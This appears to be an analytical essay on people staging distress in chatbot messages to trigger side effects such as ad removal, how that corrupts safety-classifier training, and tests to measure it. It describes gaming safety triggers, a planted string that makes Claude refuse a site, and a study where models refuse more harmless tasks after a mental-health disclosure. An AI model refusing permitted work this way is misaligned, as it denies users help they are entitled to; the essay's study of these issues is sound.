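In a hypothetical million messages, 1,000 (0.1%) come from people in genuine distress. One phrase appears in 60% of those messages and in 0.05% of the ordinary messages, where people use it in song lyrics, jokes or schoolwork. Then a rumor spreads that the phrase removes ads, and people add it to another 0.1% of the ordinary messages.

| Messages with the phrase | Before staging | After staging |
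|---|---|---|
| Genuine distress | 600 | 600 |
| Lyrics, jokes and schoolwork | 500 | 500 |
| Staged | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,100 | 2,100 |
| Share that is genuine | 55% | 29% |

The classifier flags a message if it estimates at least a 50% chance of genuine distress. If it was trained on the earlier traffic, it flags messages that contain the phrase. If the provider retrains it on the later traffic, it stops flagging them, even with every training message labeled correctly. Unless something else in the messages triggers a flag, its recall falls from 60% to zero, although the people in distress are writing exactly what they wrote before.

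Far fewer than 1,000 staged messages would be enough. The share falls below 50% after only about 100, or one in every 10,000 messages.

How the provider selects training messages matters here too. A random sample of 2,000 messages from the later traffic would contain only about four with the phrase, too few to teach the classifier much. If the provider instead selects high-scoring messages, as OpenAI did in 2022, it could collect hundreds with the phrase, and the classifier would quickly learn that most of them are not genuine.

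Real classifiers base their predictions on more than one phrase. Facebook (2018) explained that combinations of words could raise or lower its suicide classifier's confidence. A classifier might therefore learn to ignore the phrase only when it appears beside a question about running shoes. This would limit the damage, but people in real distress sometimes ask about ordinary things too, and they would lose protection.

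A lower threshold would help more, and a very low one is enough for showing a crisis line. At a threshold of 1%, the classifier would keep reacting to the phrase until about 59,000 of the million messages were staged. It would also flag many more harmless messages, which would be a problem for alerts to relatives.

### Neither label works for a staged message

The example assumed that labelers recognized every staged message. If they labeled them all as genuine instead, 1,600 of the 2,100 messages with the phrase (76%) would seem genuine. The retrained classifier would react to the phrase more confidently, so the trick would work better. It might also learn that a sad remark beside a shopping question is a strong sign of distress.

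Labeling them "not genuine" has the opposite problem, because the classifier learns to give lower scores to people who use the same words and mean them.

Gamed traffic mostly affects classifiers that judge something about the user, such as distress or age. The right label for a suicidal remark, for example, depends on who wrote it. A weapons classifier doesn't need the user's motive to label a request for nerve agent instructions, because the instructions are dangerous whoever asks for them.

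A routine check for labeling mistakes could make this worse. Markov and colleagues split their training data in half, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other. They listed the messages whose score contradicted the label and checked a random sample of the list. If more than 30% of that sample had the wrong label, people labeled the whole list again. In the phrase example, most messages with the phrase would now be labeled "not genuine", so the classifiers would predict that label for all of them. The list of suspected mistakes would then contain the 600 genuine messages and none of the staged ones. The reviewers might decide that the original labels were right, but they would have only the same text to judge from.

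### Planning for gaming in advance

Research on strategic classification examines whether a classifier can account for gaming before it happens. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who can alter their features before the Jury classifies them. In one example, a school considers how many books applicants have at home, because this predicts success. Parents who know the school does this can buy books that nobody reads.

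A Contestant with features x changes them to whichever features y give the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f(y) is 1 if the classifier accepts the Contestant and −1 if it rejects them, and c(x, y) is the cost of the change. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so the Contestant makes the change only if it costs less than 2.

To put invented numbers on the school example, suppose that children from homes with more than 50 books do better, and that each book costs 0.1. Parents will buy up to 19 books to get their child in, because 20 would cost 2, which is all that admission is worth to them. The school can therefore require 70 books. A family with 51 will buy the 19 it needs, but a family with 50 would need 20 and won't buy them, so the school admits exactly the students it wanted.

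Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal classifier for costs like these, which they call separable. For general costs, they prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, even a local optimum is hard to find.

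Requiring more books works because each one costs money. A provider could require two suicidal sentences instead of one, but someone faking can type the second in a few seconds. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. Spammers are easier to deter because removing a malicious link defeats the purpose of their message, whereas adding a suicidal remark to a question about shoes barely interferes with the question.

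Other assumptions fail too. The Jury knows how hard each change is for the Contestant to make and learns from correctly labeled examples that nobody has gamed, but a provider may have neither that knowledge nor such examples. The Contestant always wants to be accepted, which here means flagged, whereas some people in real distress try to avoid a flag. The Jury counts all mistakes equally, although missing a suicidal person is much worse than letting somebody avoid an ad.

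### When retraining doesn't settle down

Providers often respond to changing traffic by retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a model's predictions change the data it later learns from, and includes strategic classification as a special case.

Let θ stand for the classifier's settings, D(θ) for the messages people send while that classifier is in use, and ℓ(Z; θ) for its error on a message Z. The performative risk is the average error after people have reacted to the classifier:

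PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Retraining minimizes something slightly different. It chooses the settings that work best on messages people sent under the previous classifier:

θ(new) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ(old))

A classifier is stable if retraining it gives the same settings again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable classifier if

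ε < γ / β

Here ε measures how much the data changes when the classifier changes. A high γ means the error rises steeply as the settings move away from the best ones, and a low β means the slope of the error changes only gradually. Under one more condition, the stable classifier is also close to the best one.

If people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle on a stable model. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. With each retraining, the model switches between predicting 1 and predicting 0, and this continues forever.

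The phrase classifier could behave the same way. When one version reacts to the phrase, people stage distress, the genuine share of messages containing it falls to 29%, and the next version ignores it. People then stop staging distress, the share returns to 55%, and the following version reacts to the phrase again. Every second version would miss the 600 genuine messages.

The classifier could also get stuck. If 200 of the 1,000 staged messages keep coming because people haven't noticed that the trick stopped working, the share recovers only to 46%, and the classifier continues to ignore the phrase. Its estimate is accurate and retraining doesn't change it, but the classifier still misses the 600 genuine messages.

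Stability is therefore a poor goal by itself. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding a stable point maximize performative risk instead of minimizing it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can be accurate in a strong statistical sense on the data it produces and still have the highest possible risk.

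The convergence result probably doesn't apply to safety classifiers like the one in the example. If an estimate moves from 51% to 49%, the side effect disappears, so a tiny change in the classifier can cause a large change in users' behavior. The error of a neural network also generally lacks the bowl shape that the proof requires. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the second problem by describing the data in terms of the model's predictions instead of its settings, but that doesn't make users' reactions more gradual.

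The theory also assumes that the same classifier always produces the same data. A trick that spreads on social media breaks this assumption, because people write differently after they hear about it even if the classifier hasn't changed.

Testing a new classifier in the background, as Cunningham and colleagues did, can't reveal these reactions, because users have no reason to respond to a classifier that doesn't affect their answers. This matters little for a weapons classifier, but a distress classifier that looked precise in such a test could become much less precise once its flags started removing ads.

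### Who pays for a stricter classifier

In the school example, families with 51 to 69 books have to buy more, although their children deserved a place all along. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden. They define it as

B = E[lowest cost of getting accepted | the person deserves it]

"The Social Cost of Strategic Classification" proves that, for a broad class of costs, a classifier that resists gaming better than the best ordinary one also imposes a higher social burden. Disadvantaged groups can bear more of this burden, and the gap between groups grows as the institution's decisions become more accurate. The paper uses the example of credit scores, where even reliable borrowers open extra credit lines to improve their scores.

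A stricter distress classifier could have a similar effect on people who write in a second language. Suppose it requires a second explicit sentence, which takes 400 of the 600 genuine users 10 seconds to write and the other 200 a minute. The average added time is about 27 seconds, but the 200 slower writers account for three quarters of the total.

This comparison still understates the harm. A loan applicant may know that another credit line would help, but someone in crisis doesn't know that it would take another sentence to trigger the classifier, so they probably won't get the crisis line.

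Setting different thresholds for different groups could make the burden more equal. However, *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) finds that a simple constraint on those thresholds doesn't guarantee a small gap in burden between groups. In its simulations, the gap could grow much larger when people's features varied more. A chatbot provider would also have to know or guess each user's group.

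### Ways to protect the training data

Training on data from outside live traffic is the most reliable way to keep staged messages out, but generated distress may not resemble how people really write. OpenAI's classifier improved greatly in 2022 from training on live messages, which is some evidence of this, although today's language models write much more convincing text. Markov and colleagues also found that adding a large amount of generated text without checking its labels made their classifier worse.

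Staged messages can still affect a classifier trained this way if the provider uses live traffic to set its threshold. Suppose the provider always flags the 0.1% of messages with the highest scores, and all messages with the phrase tie for the top score. Before staging, it flags 1,000 of the 1,100 messages with the phrase, including about 545 genuine ones. After staging, 2,100 messages have the phrase, but the provider still flags only 1,000 of them, including about 286 genuine ones. Setting the threshold on a fixed collection such as WildChat avoids this, but the collection gradually becomes outdated.

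An account's history could help a provider recognize staged distress, for example when the same sad remark keeps reappearing. OpenAI already uses earlier signs of distress to interpret ambiguous requests. But someone who opens an account during their first crisis has no history, and a persistent faker gradually builds a convincing one. Someone with long-lasting depression may also repeat the same remark for months without faking it.

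Another remedy is to give each message two labels, one for whether it expresses suicidal thoughts and one for whether the writer seems sincere. The classifier could then still learn what distress sounds like from staged messages. However, the second label would often be a guess. Anthropic describes users' intentions in these conversations as "often genuinely ambiguous". Even the professionals in the 1998 hospital study couldn't reliably tell who wasn't faking, and people who label chatbot messages have only the text. Labelers might also doubt some groups more than others, as doctors seem to do when they diagnose malingering.

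A provider could also leave suspected staged messages out of the training data, but even a good filter may not be enough. Suppose it removed 80% of the staged messages in the phrase example and 10% of the genuine ones by mistake. Of the 1,240 remaining messages with the phrase, 540 (44%) would be genuine, so the classifier would still ignore the phrase. Removing 95% of the staged messages, with the same 10% of genuine ones lost, would raise the share to about 76%.

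Among genuine remarks, the filter would be most likely to remove those that look staged, such as one sentence about suicide in a request for a recipe. The classifier would then be trained on few examples of people who reveal their distress that way.

If the filter worked perfectly, the share in the training data would return to 55%, and the classifier would react to the phrase again. The trick would also work again, and only 29% of the live messages with the phrase would be genuine. A provider should probably accept that for a crisis line.

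## Separating safety behaviors from product features, and testing the separation

Filtering staged messages out of training data doesn't change people's reason for sending them. A provider could weaken that reason by ending the side effect or by letting people get it another way. Whether this is wise depends on the side effect, because some of the changes people seek by faking distress also help people in a real crisis.

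### The cases side by side

| Case | Who triggers it | What they gain | Was there an open switch? | What record is distorted | How the provider responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing at Google | The searcher | No AI summary | Only a Web filter after each search | Counts of angry or explicit searches | No known response to the trick |
| Sad remark in ChatGPT | The user | No ads in that conversation | Yes, but it costs messages and tools | Weekly estimates of distress | Passing remarks may not count |
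| Under-18 label in ChatGPT | An adult with a false birth date | No ads on the account | Yes, at the same cost | The measured accuracy of the age model | Age prediction can override the stated age |
| Emotional message in ChatGPT, 2025 | The user | At first, perhaps a reasoning model | For paying users, the model picker | Counts of sensitive messages | Sent most such messages to the fast model from October |
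| Test string on a web page | The site's owner | Claude stays away | Partly, through robots.txt | The visitor's refusals | Disabled the string |
| Flagged request to Fable | The user | An answer from Opus | Yes, the model picker | Benchmark scores and evaluations | Charges for some refusals |
| Suicide threat in a hospital | The patient | A bed and meals | Rarely | Diagnoses and admissions | Doctors seldom record their suspicions |

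Deliberate use is well documented for Google, the test string and hospital beds. For the ads, the age label, ChatGPT's model switching and the fallback from Fable, the evidence shows only a mechanism and sometimes an incentive.

In the documented cases, people had no convenient way to get what they wanted openly. Vice found the cleaner ways of removing Google's summary mostly too technical or cumbersome for the average person, though it considered adding "-ai" fairly simple. Fable users can choose Opus directly, and they don't seem to have invented virology questions to reach it. But seven cases are too few to establish a rule. People are also more willing to admit swearing at a search engine than faking suicidal thoughts, so the lack of reports about ads may partly reflect embarrassment.

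### Why people shouldn't have to feign danger

It is ordinary to want a plain list of links or a page without ads. If the easiest way to get either is to seem angry, ill or underage, the product rewards people for giving it false information about themselves.

Separation would also help people who tell the truth. One of the ChatGPT subscribers Nield quotes argued that adults should choose the model that suits their "workflow, context, and risk tolerance", and complained that the router had turned the model picker into "UI theater". This user wanted to avoid the side effect of being switched to another model. If safety triggers didn't cause that switch, this person could mention a death in the family without losing the model they had chosen.

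*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) measured how often AI agents refuse harmless tasks when a user discloses a mental health condition. The study presented 176 harmless tasks, modeled on harmful ones, in three ways: with no introduction, with a short biography about an ordinary job and hobbies, and with the same biography plus the sentence "I have a mental health condition." Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the tasks without an introduction, 38.1% with the biography and 46.0% with the added sentence.

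The sentence itself therefore accounts for about 8 percentage points, or 14 of the 176 tasks. The effect was smaller in several other models and not always statistically reliable. Yildirim also tested three models with sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness. These didn't consistently have the same effect, so the models may have been reacting to mental health in particular. Anthropic has since released several Opus models, which may behave differently.

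These refusals seem to have protected no one, since the tasks were harmless. A person who mentioned their condition to get more considerate help would sometimes have received no help.

### When the side effect is part of the protection

In a crisis, the tone and length of an answer can matter as much as its content. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbot replies with guidelines for mental health first aid, which teach ordinary people how to support someone until a professional can take over. Practitioners and people who had experienced mental health conditions wrote the guidelines together, and each recommendation needed the support of 80% of each group. The guidelines warn against overwhelming the person with information.

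The researchers sent eight language models 840 short statements, most of which described symptoms of depression or anxiety. The replies averaged 358 words, with model averages ranging from 145 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 808 for Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. Helplines appeared 66% of the way through a reply on average. When Gemma included one, an average of 885 words came before it.

If a provider made its crisis replies as long as its ordinary ones to separate safety behaviors from product features, some people would probably stop reading before they reached the phone number. This is an inference from guidelines written for human helpers. Benson and colleagues didn't test whether shorter replies lead people in distress to read more carefully or call a helpline more often.

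OpenAI treats tone as protection too. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts on ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, partly to de-escalate these conversations. In the statement Willison quotes, Turley described the model switch as a way to handle such conversations "with extra care". The absence of ads also protects people in distress.

An open switch could also weaken the protection by accident. In experiments by Benson and colleagues, opening with an instruction such as "Don't try to help me" made nearly all the models less likely to refer the user to a professional or a helpline. Telling the model to play a fantasy character cut referrals by more than 50% in most models. The first-aid guidelines recommend offering such resources even to a person who seems reluctant. A setting for blunt answers or a playful persona might therefore remove helpline referrals as a side effect,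 and the user might not know.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI can keep ads out of every conversation about grief and also give other people a better way to avoid ads. Separation then means that nobody has to trigger the safety behavior to avoid ads, while people in a crisis still get ad-free conversations automatically.

### Removing, offering or pricing a side effect

Removing a side effect is the right choice when it protects nobody. Anthropic could return users to Fable after a virology question, and a developer could train a model to stop refusing harmless tasks from people who mention their mental health. Google could show its summary on searches that contain swear words. If Gizmodo is right that Google disables the summary to keep Gemini from repeating expletives, Google could instead leave them out of the summary. Swearing would then no longer remove the summary,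 but annoyed users would still have no setting to turn it off and would probably add "-ai" to their searches instead.

Removal can also hurt people who weren't exploiting the behavior. When Anthropic disabled the test string, website owners lost a trick and developers lost a convenient test. Removing the ad exclusion would be much worse, because people in real distress would see the ads.

A provider can instead offer the benefit openly to everyone. The best evidence for this approach is the California housing trial, which reduced psychiatric emergency visits but didn't measure faking. ChatGPT's warmth setting is another example, and it costs much less to provide.

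Offering the benefit as a separate feature is harder when it disadvantages someone else. Ads help pay for free messages, so OpenAI can't easily remove them for everyone who asks. A website owner who blocks Claude makes the site less useful to Claude's users. Blocking Claude openly is still better than planting a trigger, because users can learn that the site blocks Claude instead of seeing an unexplained safety warning.

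OpenAI promises to always offer a free way to avoid ads, but its Ads-Free setting comes with less access. When people using it run out of messages, ChatGPT may show a banner that lets them turn the ads back on to get more.

The switch doesn't have to be free to prevent staging. Let c be what it costs the user, in lost messages for instance. If c is less than the value of avoiding the ads, a successful staged trigger saves the user c, because they could have used the switch instead. Staging then pays only when

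p(c − k) > e

Here p is the chance that the trigger works, k the disadvantage of being in the safety mode and e the effort. In the earlier example of a user who would give up 30 seconds to avoid ads, p was one half, k was 10 seconds and e was 5 seconds. If the switch costs the equivalent of 15 seconds, the left side is 2.5, which is less than e, so the user is better off using the switch. At 25 seconds it is 7.5, which is more than e, so the user is better off staging the trigger. The break-even price is 20 seconds.

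OpenAI could therefore reduce the incentive to trigger safety behaviors by loosening the restrictions on Ads-Free, without removing them all. Go subscribers, who can't use the setting on their plan, probably have to give up the most to avoid ads.

A provider can also charge for the trigger itself, as Anthropic does when it bills for refusals. This raises k for people who stage triggers, but it also charges everyone else whose request gets flagged, including honest virologists. A charge for using an open switch would affect only the people who choose to use it. Charging for expressions of distress would be indefensible, because a person who expected to lose messages for mentioning suicide might not mention it.

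### Rude and threatening prompts

A provider needs to know how much a trigger changes a model's answers before deciding what to separate. Several research teams have tested milder cues, such as politeness and threats, by asking a model the same questions in different tones. Rudeness isn't usually a safety trigger, but these experiments show how easily a small effect can appear and disappear.

The best-known result is from *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), which put prefixes ranging from "Would you be so kind" to "Hey gofer, figure this out" before 50 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o answered 84.8% correctly with very rude prefixes and 80.8% with very polite ones.

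A difference of four percentage points on a 50-question test is two questions. The researchers ran the test ten times and found the difference statistically significant, but repeating the same 50 questions shows only that the result holds for those questions. ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answer key.

The same researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026, and the advantage almost vanished. In *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), GPT-4o got 82.6% of the 50 questions right with very rude prefixes and 82.2% with very polite ones. Accuracy was lowest with neutral questions, at 80.4%, whereas in the first study it had been higher with neutral questions than with polite ones.

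They also tried threats, such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you", on 570 questions from 57 subjects. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) describes a later experiment that again used 570 questions, but with a different threat and an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Neutral, first experiment | Threat, first experiment | Neutral, step by step | Threat, step by step |
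|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 79.3% | 87.8% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 71.2% | 86.4% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 64.2% | 88.3% | 87.0% |

The threat lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points in the first experiment and had no effect on it in the second. For three of the four models, the effect changed direction. The researchers had suggested that GPT-5-nano might misclassify hostility as an attempt to bypass its safeguards and put its effort into checking policy instead of answering. They called such explanations speculative, and the second experiment gives this one little support because its threat was also hostile.

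Other teams have also found small or inconsistent effects. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on about 1,450 questions in six subjects. Rudeness significantly lowered accuracy only in some humanities subjects, and the effects mostly lost significance when the researchers combined the subjects. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, found that politeness sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, and that it is hard to predict which. Tone can therefore change individual answers even when its average effect is near zero.

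In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to staged distress. They put sentences expressing feelings such as sadness, fear or anger before questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed only slightly, though the changes were less predictable on questions about social situations. On medical exam questions, "I am extremely sad" had only a little more effect than "I am sad." Pretending to be sad therefore probably won't make answers much more accurate.

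Tone seems to affect the length of answers much more than their accuracy. In the step-by-step experiment, accuracy varied by at most 3 points between tones, while switching from the tone with the longest answers to the one with the shortest could cut the text by 13% to 44%, depending on the model. Developers pay for that text, so this side effect could save them money.

However, the rude prefix included an instruction not to "give any extra text", and the polite one included a request to evaluate the question "carefully", so the models may simply have followed these instructions. Tom's Guide's *Research says being 'rude' to ChatGPT makes it more efficient* has the same problem. Its writer got shorter answers to rude prompts in an informal test of five questions, but those prompts included "Stop rambling" and "Enough fluff". The writer concluded that bluntness, rather than rudeness, had made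 the difference, so someone who wants a short answer can ask for one politely.

### Advice to a distressed user

Shin, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, tested whether a model gives different advice to someone who is upset. Multiple-choice questions can't show this, so they used three risky plans. In one plan, a 29-year-old office worker with 500 followers, about $75 a month in writing income and six months of savings wants to quit the job and write full time.

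Six commercial models received the same facts in one of three forms: in one message, spread over several messages, or spread over several messages with expressions of burnout and desperation. One of the six, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how strongly each reply encouraged the plan on a scale from 0 to 100, without being told which version the reply answered. The average was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the longer conversation and 31.5 for the distressed one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also one of the six, rescored all the replies, and its scores showed a similar increase with distress.

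The middle version makes the result convincing. Part of the increase from 12.2 to 31.5 may come from having a longer conversation, and without that version the whole increase might have looked like an effect of emotion. Encouragement rose significantly with distress in five of the six models. The exception, Claude Opus 4.8, became slightly more cautious, but that change could be due to chance.

Models can therefore give worse advice when a user is distressed. Sycophancy toward an upset user could explain this result without any safety behavior being triggered. But a provider that checked only whether its replies to distressed people were warm could miss the worse advice.

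The study also shows that incomplete replies can hide an effect. At first, technical limits cut off some replies or left them empty, so two of the most capable models seemed resistant to emotion. Both showed the effect once Shin and colleagues had collected complete replies.

### OpenAI's check of its safety notes

ChatGPT can carry notes called safety summaries from one conversation to another, so a remark about suicide could in principle affect a later answer about running shoes. OpenAI compared answers in everyday chats with and without these notes. In May 2026, it reported that the answers "remained broadly comparable" and that users had no meaningful preference between the two.

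This is encouraging, but OpenAI didn't give the number of comparisons or a margin of error. If 100 comparisons had split evenly, the true preference could have been from about 40% to 60%. With 1,000 comparisons, the range would be about 47% to 53%. An even split could also result from a benefit in some conversations and harm in others.

OpenAI also scored the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. These scores probably can't be used to detect staging, because a note that accurately records what a user wrote would presumably count as factual even if the user had made it up.

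### A paired test

Nobody seems to have published a paired test that covers all the side effects of a chatbot's safety behavior. Such a test could work as follows.

Testers start with several hundred ordinary requests, such as questions about running shoes, recipes and spreadsheet formulas. They write three versions of each: the plain request, one with an added neutral sentence such as "I got back from my holiday last week", and one with an added sentence of similar length about distress. The neutral sentence is needed because any added detail may change an answer, as Yildirim's biography did. Testers send each version in a new chat, in random order. They use separate accounts for each version, all with the same plan and settings, so that memory or a safety note from one chat can't affect another.

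| What to compare | How | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Raters pick the better answer without knowing the version | Condolences give the version away |
| Length | Count the words that answer the request | A crisis line adds words that should be there |
| Model | Check the label or usage record | The product may not show a switch |
| Speed | Measure the time to a complete answer | Servers may be busier at some times |
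| Price | Add up all charges, including refusals | A retry may cost extra |
| Ads | Count the replies with an ad | Many ordinary replies have none |

To keep the raters blind, someone else would first remove the condolences and crisis resources from all the answers. The raters would then judge only the advice about shoes. This can't hide every difference in tone, so the testers should also ask the raters to guess which version they are reading. If the raters guess correctly much more than half the time, the comparison wasn't blind.

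The number of comparisons depends on how small a difference the testers want to detect. Suppose raters would prefer the answers without the trigger 55% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no preference. The usual formula gives

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real preference, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real preference of 55%. Detecting a 60% preference would take about 190 comparisons, while a 52% preference would take about 4,900. If raters call a third of the pairs equally good, the testers need about 1,170 pairs to get 780 choices. Each pair should come from a different request, because repeating 78 requests ten times would have the same weakness as the first Penn State study.

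SE Ranking's test of commercial healthcare prompts found ads on 29% of replies. If that is the normal rate and the trigger reduces it to 10%, about 70 requests for each version would usually be enough to detect the drop.

Failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. If the 780 choices split exactly evenly, the true preference could still be anywhere from 46.5% to 53.5%. The provider should decide beforehand how large a difference it would accept.

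A chatbot that ignored the remark about distress would give the same answers with or without it, and so pass every comparison in the table, but it would offer no support to users who meant the remark. The testers therefore also have to check that each reply to such a remark contains the right support. They should include mild remarks as well as severe ones, because in the experiment by Benson and colleagues, referrals rose sharply at the first mild symptom and then less consistently as symptoms got worse.

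If the provider adds an open switch, it should test that too. Testers could turn on the ad-free or blunt mode and then write messages modeled on a real crisis. The replies should still include the helpline and keep the careful tone. The testers should not need help themselves, and should give the provider a list of their accounts afterward.

### A randomized test of an open switch

A paired test can measure what people would gain by staging a trigger, but not how many do it. To estimate that, OpenAI could give a random half of the users who see ads a setting to turn them off without losing messages or tools, while the other half kept the current options. OpenAI would then compare how many users in each group its systems flag for possible suicidal planning or intent.

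Suppose the weekly share is 0.15% in the group without the new switch and 0.11% in the group with it. The drop as a share of the original rate is

(0.15 − 0.11) / 0.15 ≈ 27%

Users therefore probably staged about 27% of the flags to avoid ads. The remaining 73% would include genuine cases, accidental false alarms and flags staged for other reasons.

OpenAI should compare everyone who was offered the switch with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it, because people who turn off ads may differ from those who leave them on in ways that affect their risk of suicide. For the same reason, it couldn't simply compare free users with Plus subscribers, who never see ads but are probably richer and use ChatGPT differently.

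The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- People who stage distress to avoid ads notice the switch and stop. If only half of them do, the same drop means that about 53% of the original flags were staged.
- The switch doesn't change how much people use ChatGPT. If they chat more without ads, they have more opportunities to mention real distress, and the estimate will be too low.
- The switch doesn't change real distress or people's willingness to write about it.
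- OpenAI uses the same classifier and threshold for both groups.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. Somebody may really be suicidal and say so partly to remove the ads, just as a hospital patient can be in danger and also want a bed. With the switch available, this person might not mention being suicidal, and the calculation would count them as staging. Even a reliable estimate of 27% would give OpenAI no reason to doubt a particular user.

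The test would need many users because flags are rare. With about 127,000 users in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the share of users flagged from 0.15% to 0.11%. But that would mean only roughly 190 flagged users in one group and 140 in the other, so the share of flags that were staged could be anywhere from 9% to 41%. A million users in each group would narrow that range to about 21% to 32%. At about $2 of advertising revenue per user a year, giving a million people the switch for four weeks would cost OpenAI at most around $150,000.

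Google could run a similar test with less risk, since nobody's safety depends on whether an AI summary appears above an everyday question. It could give half of its users an off switch for AI Overviews and count searches that contain swear words. A fall in that count would be a fairly direct measure of how often people swear to avoid the summaries.

Neither test takes protection away from anyone. In the paired test, people who are not in danger write the triggers. In the randomized test, both groups keep the crisis line, human review and the rule against ads in sensitive conversations, and one group gets an extra option. OpenAI could measure staging more directly by showing ads in half of all flagged conversations and seeing who stops mentioning suicide, but some of those people would be in real danger, and they would learn that asking for help brings up an ad.
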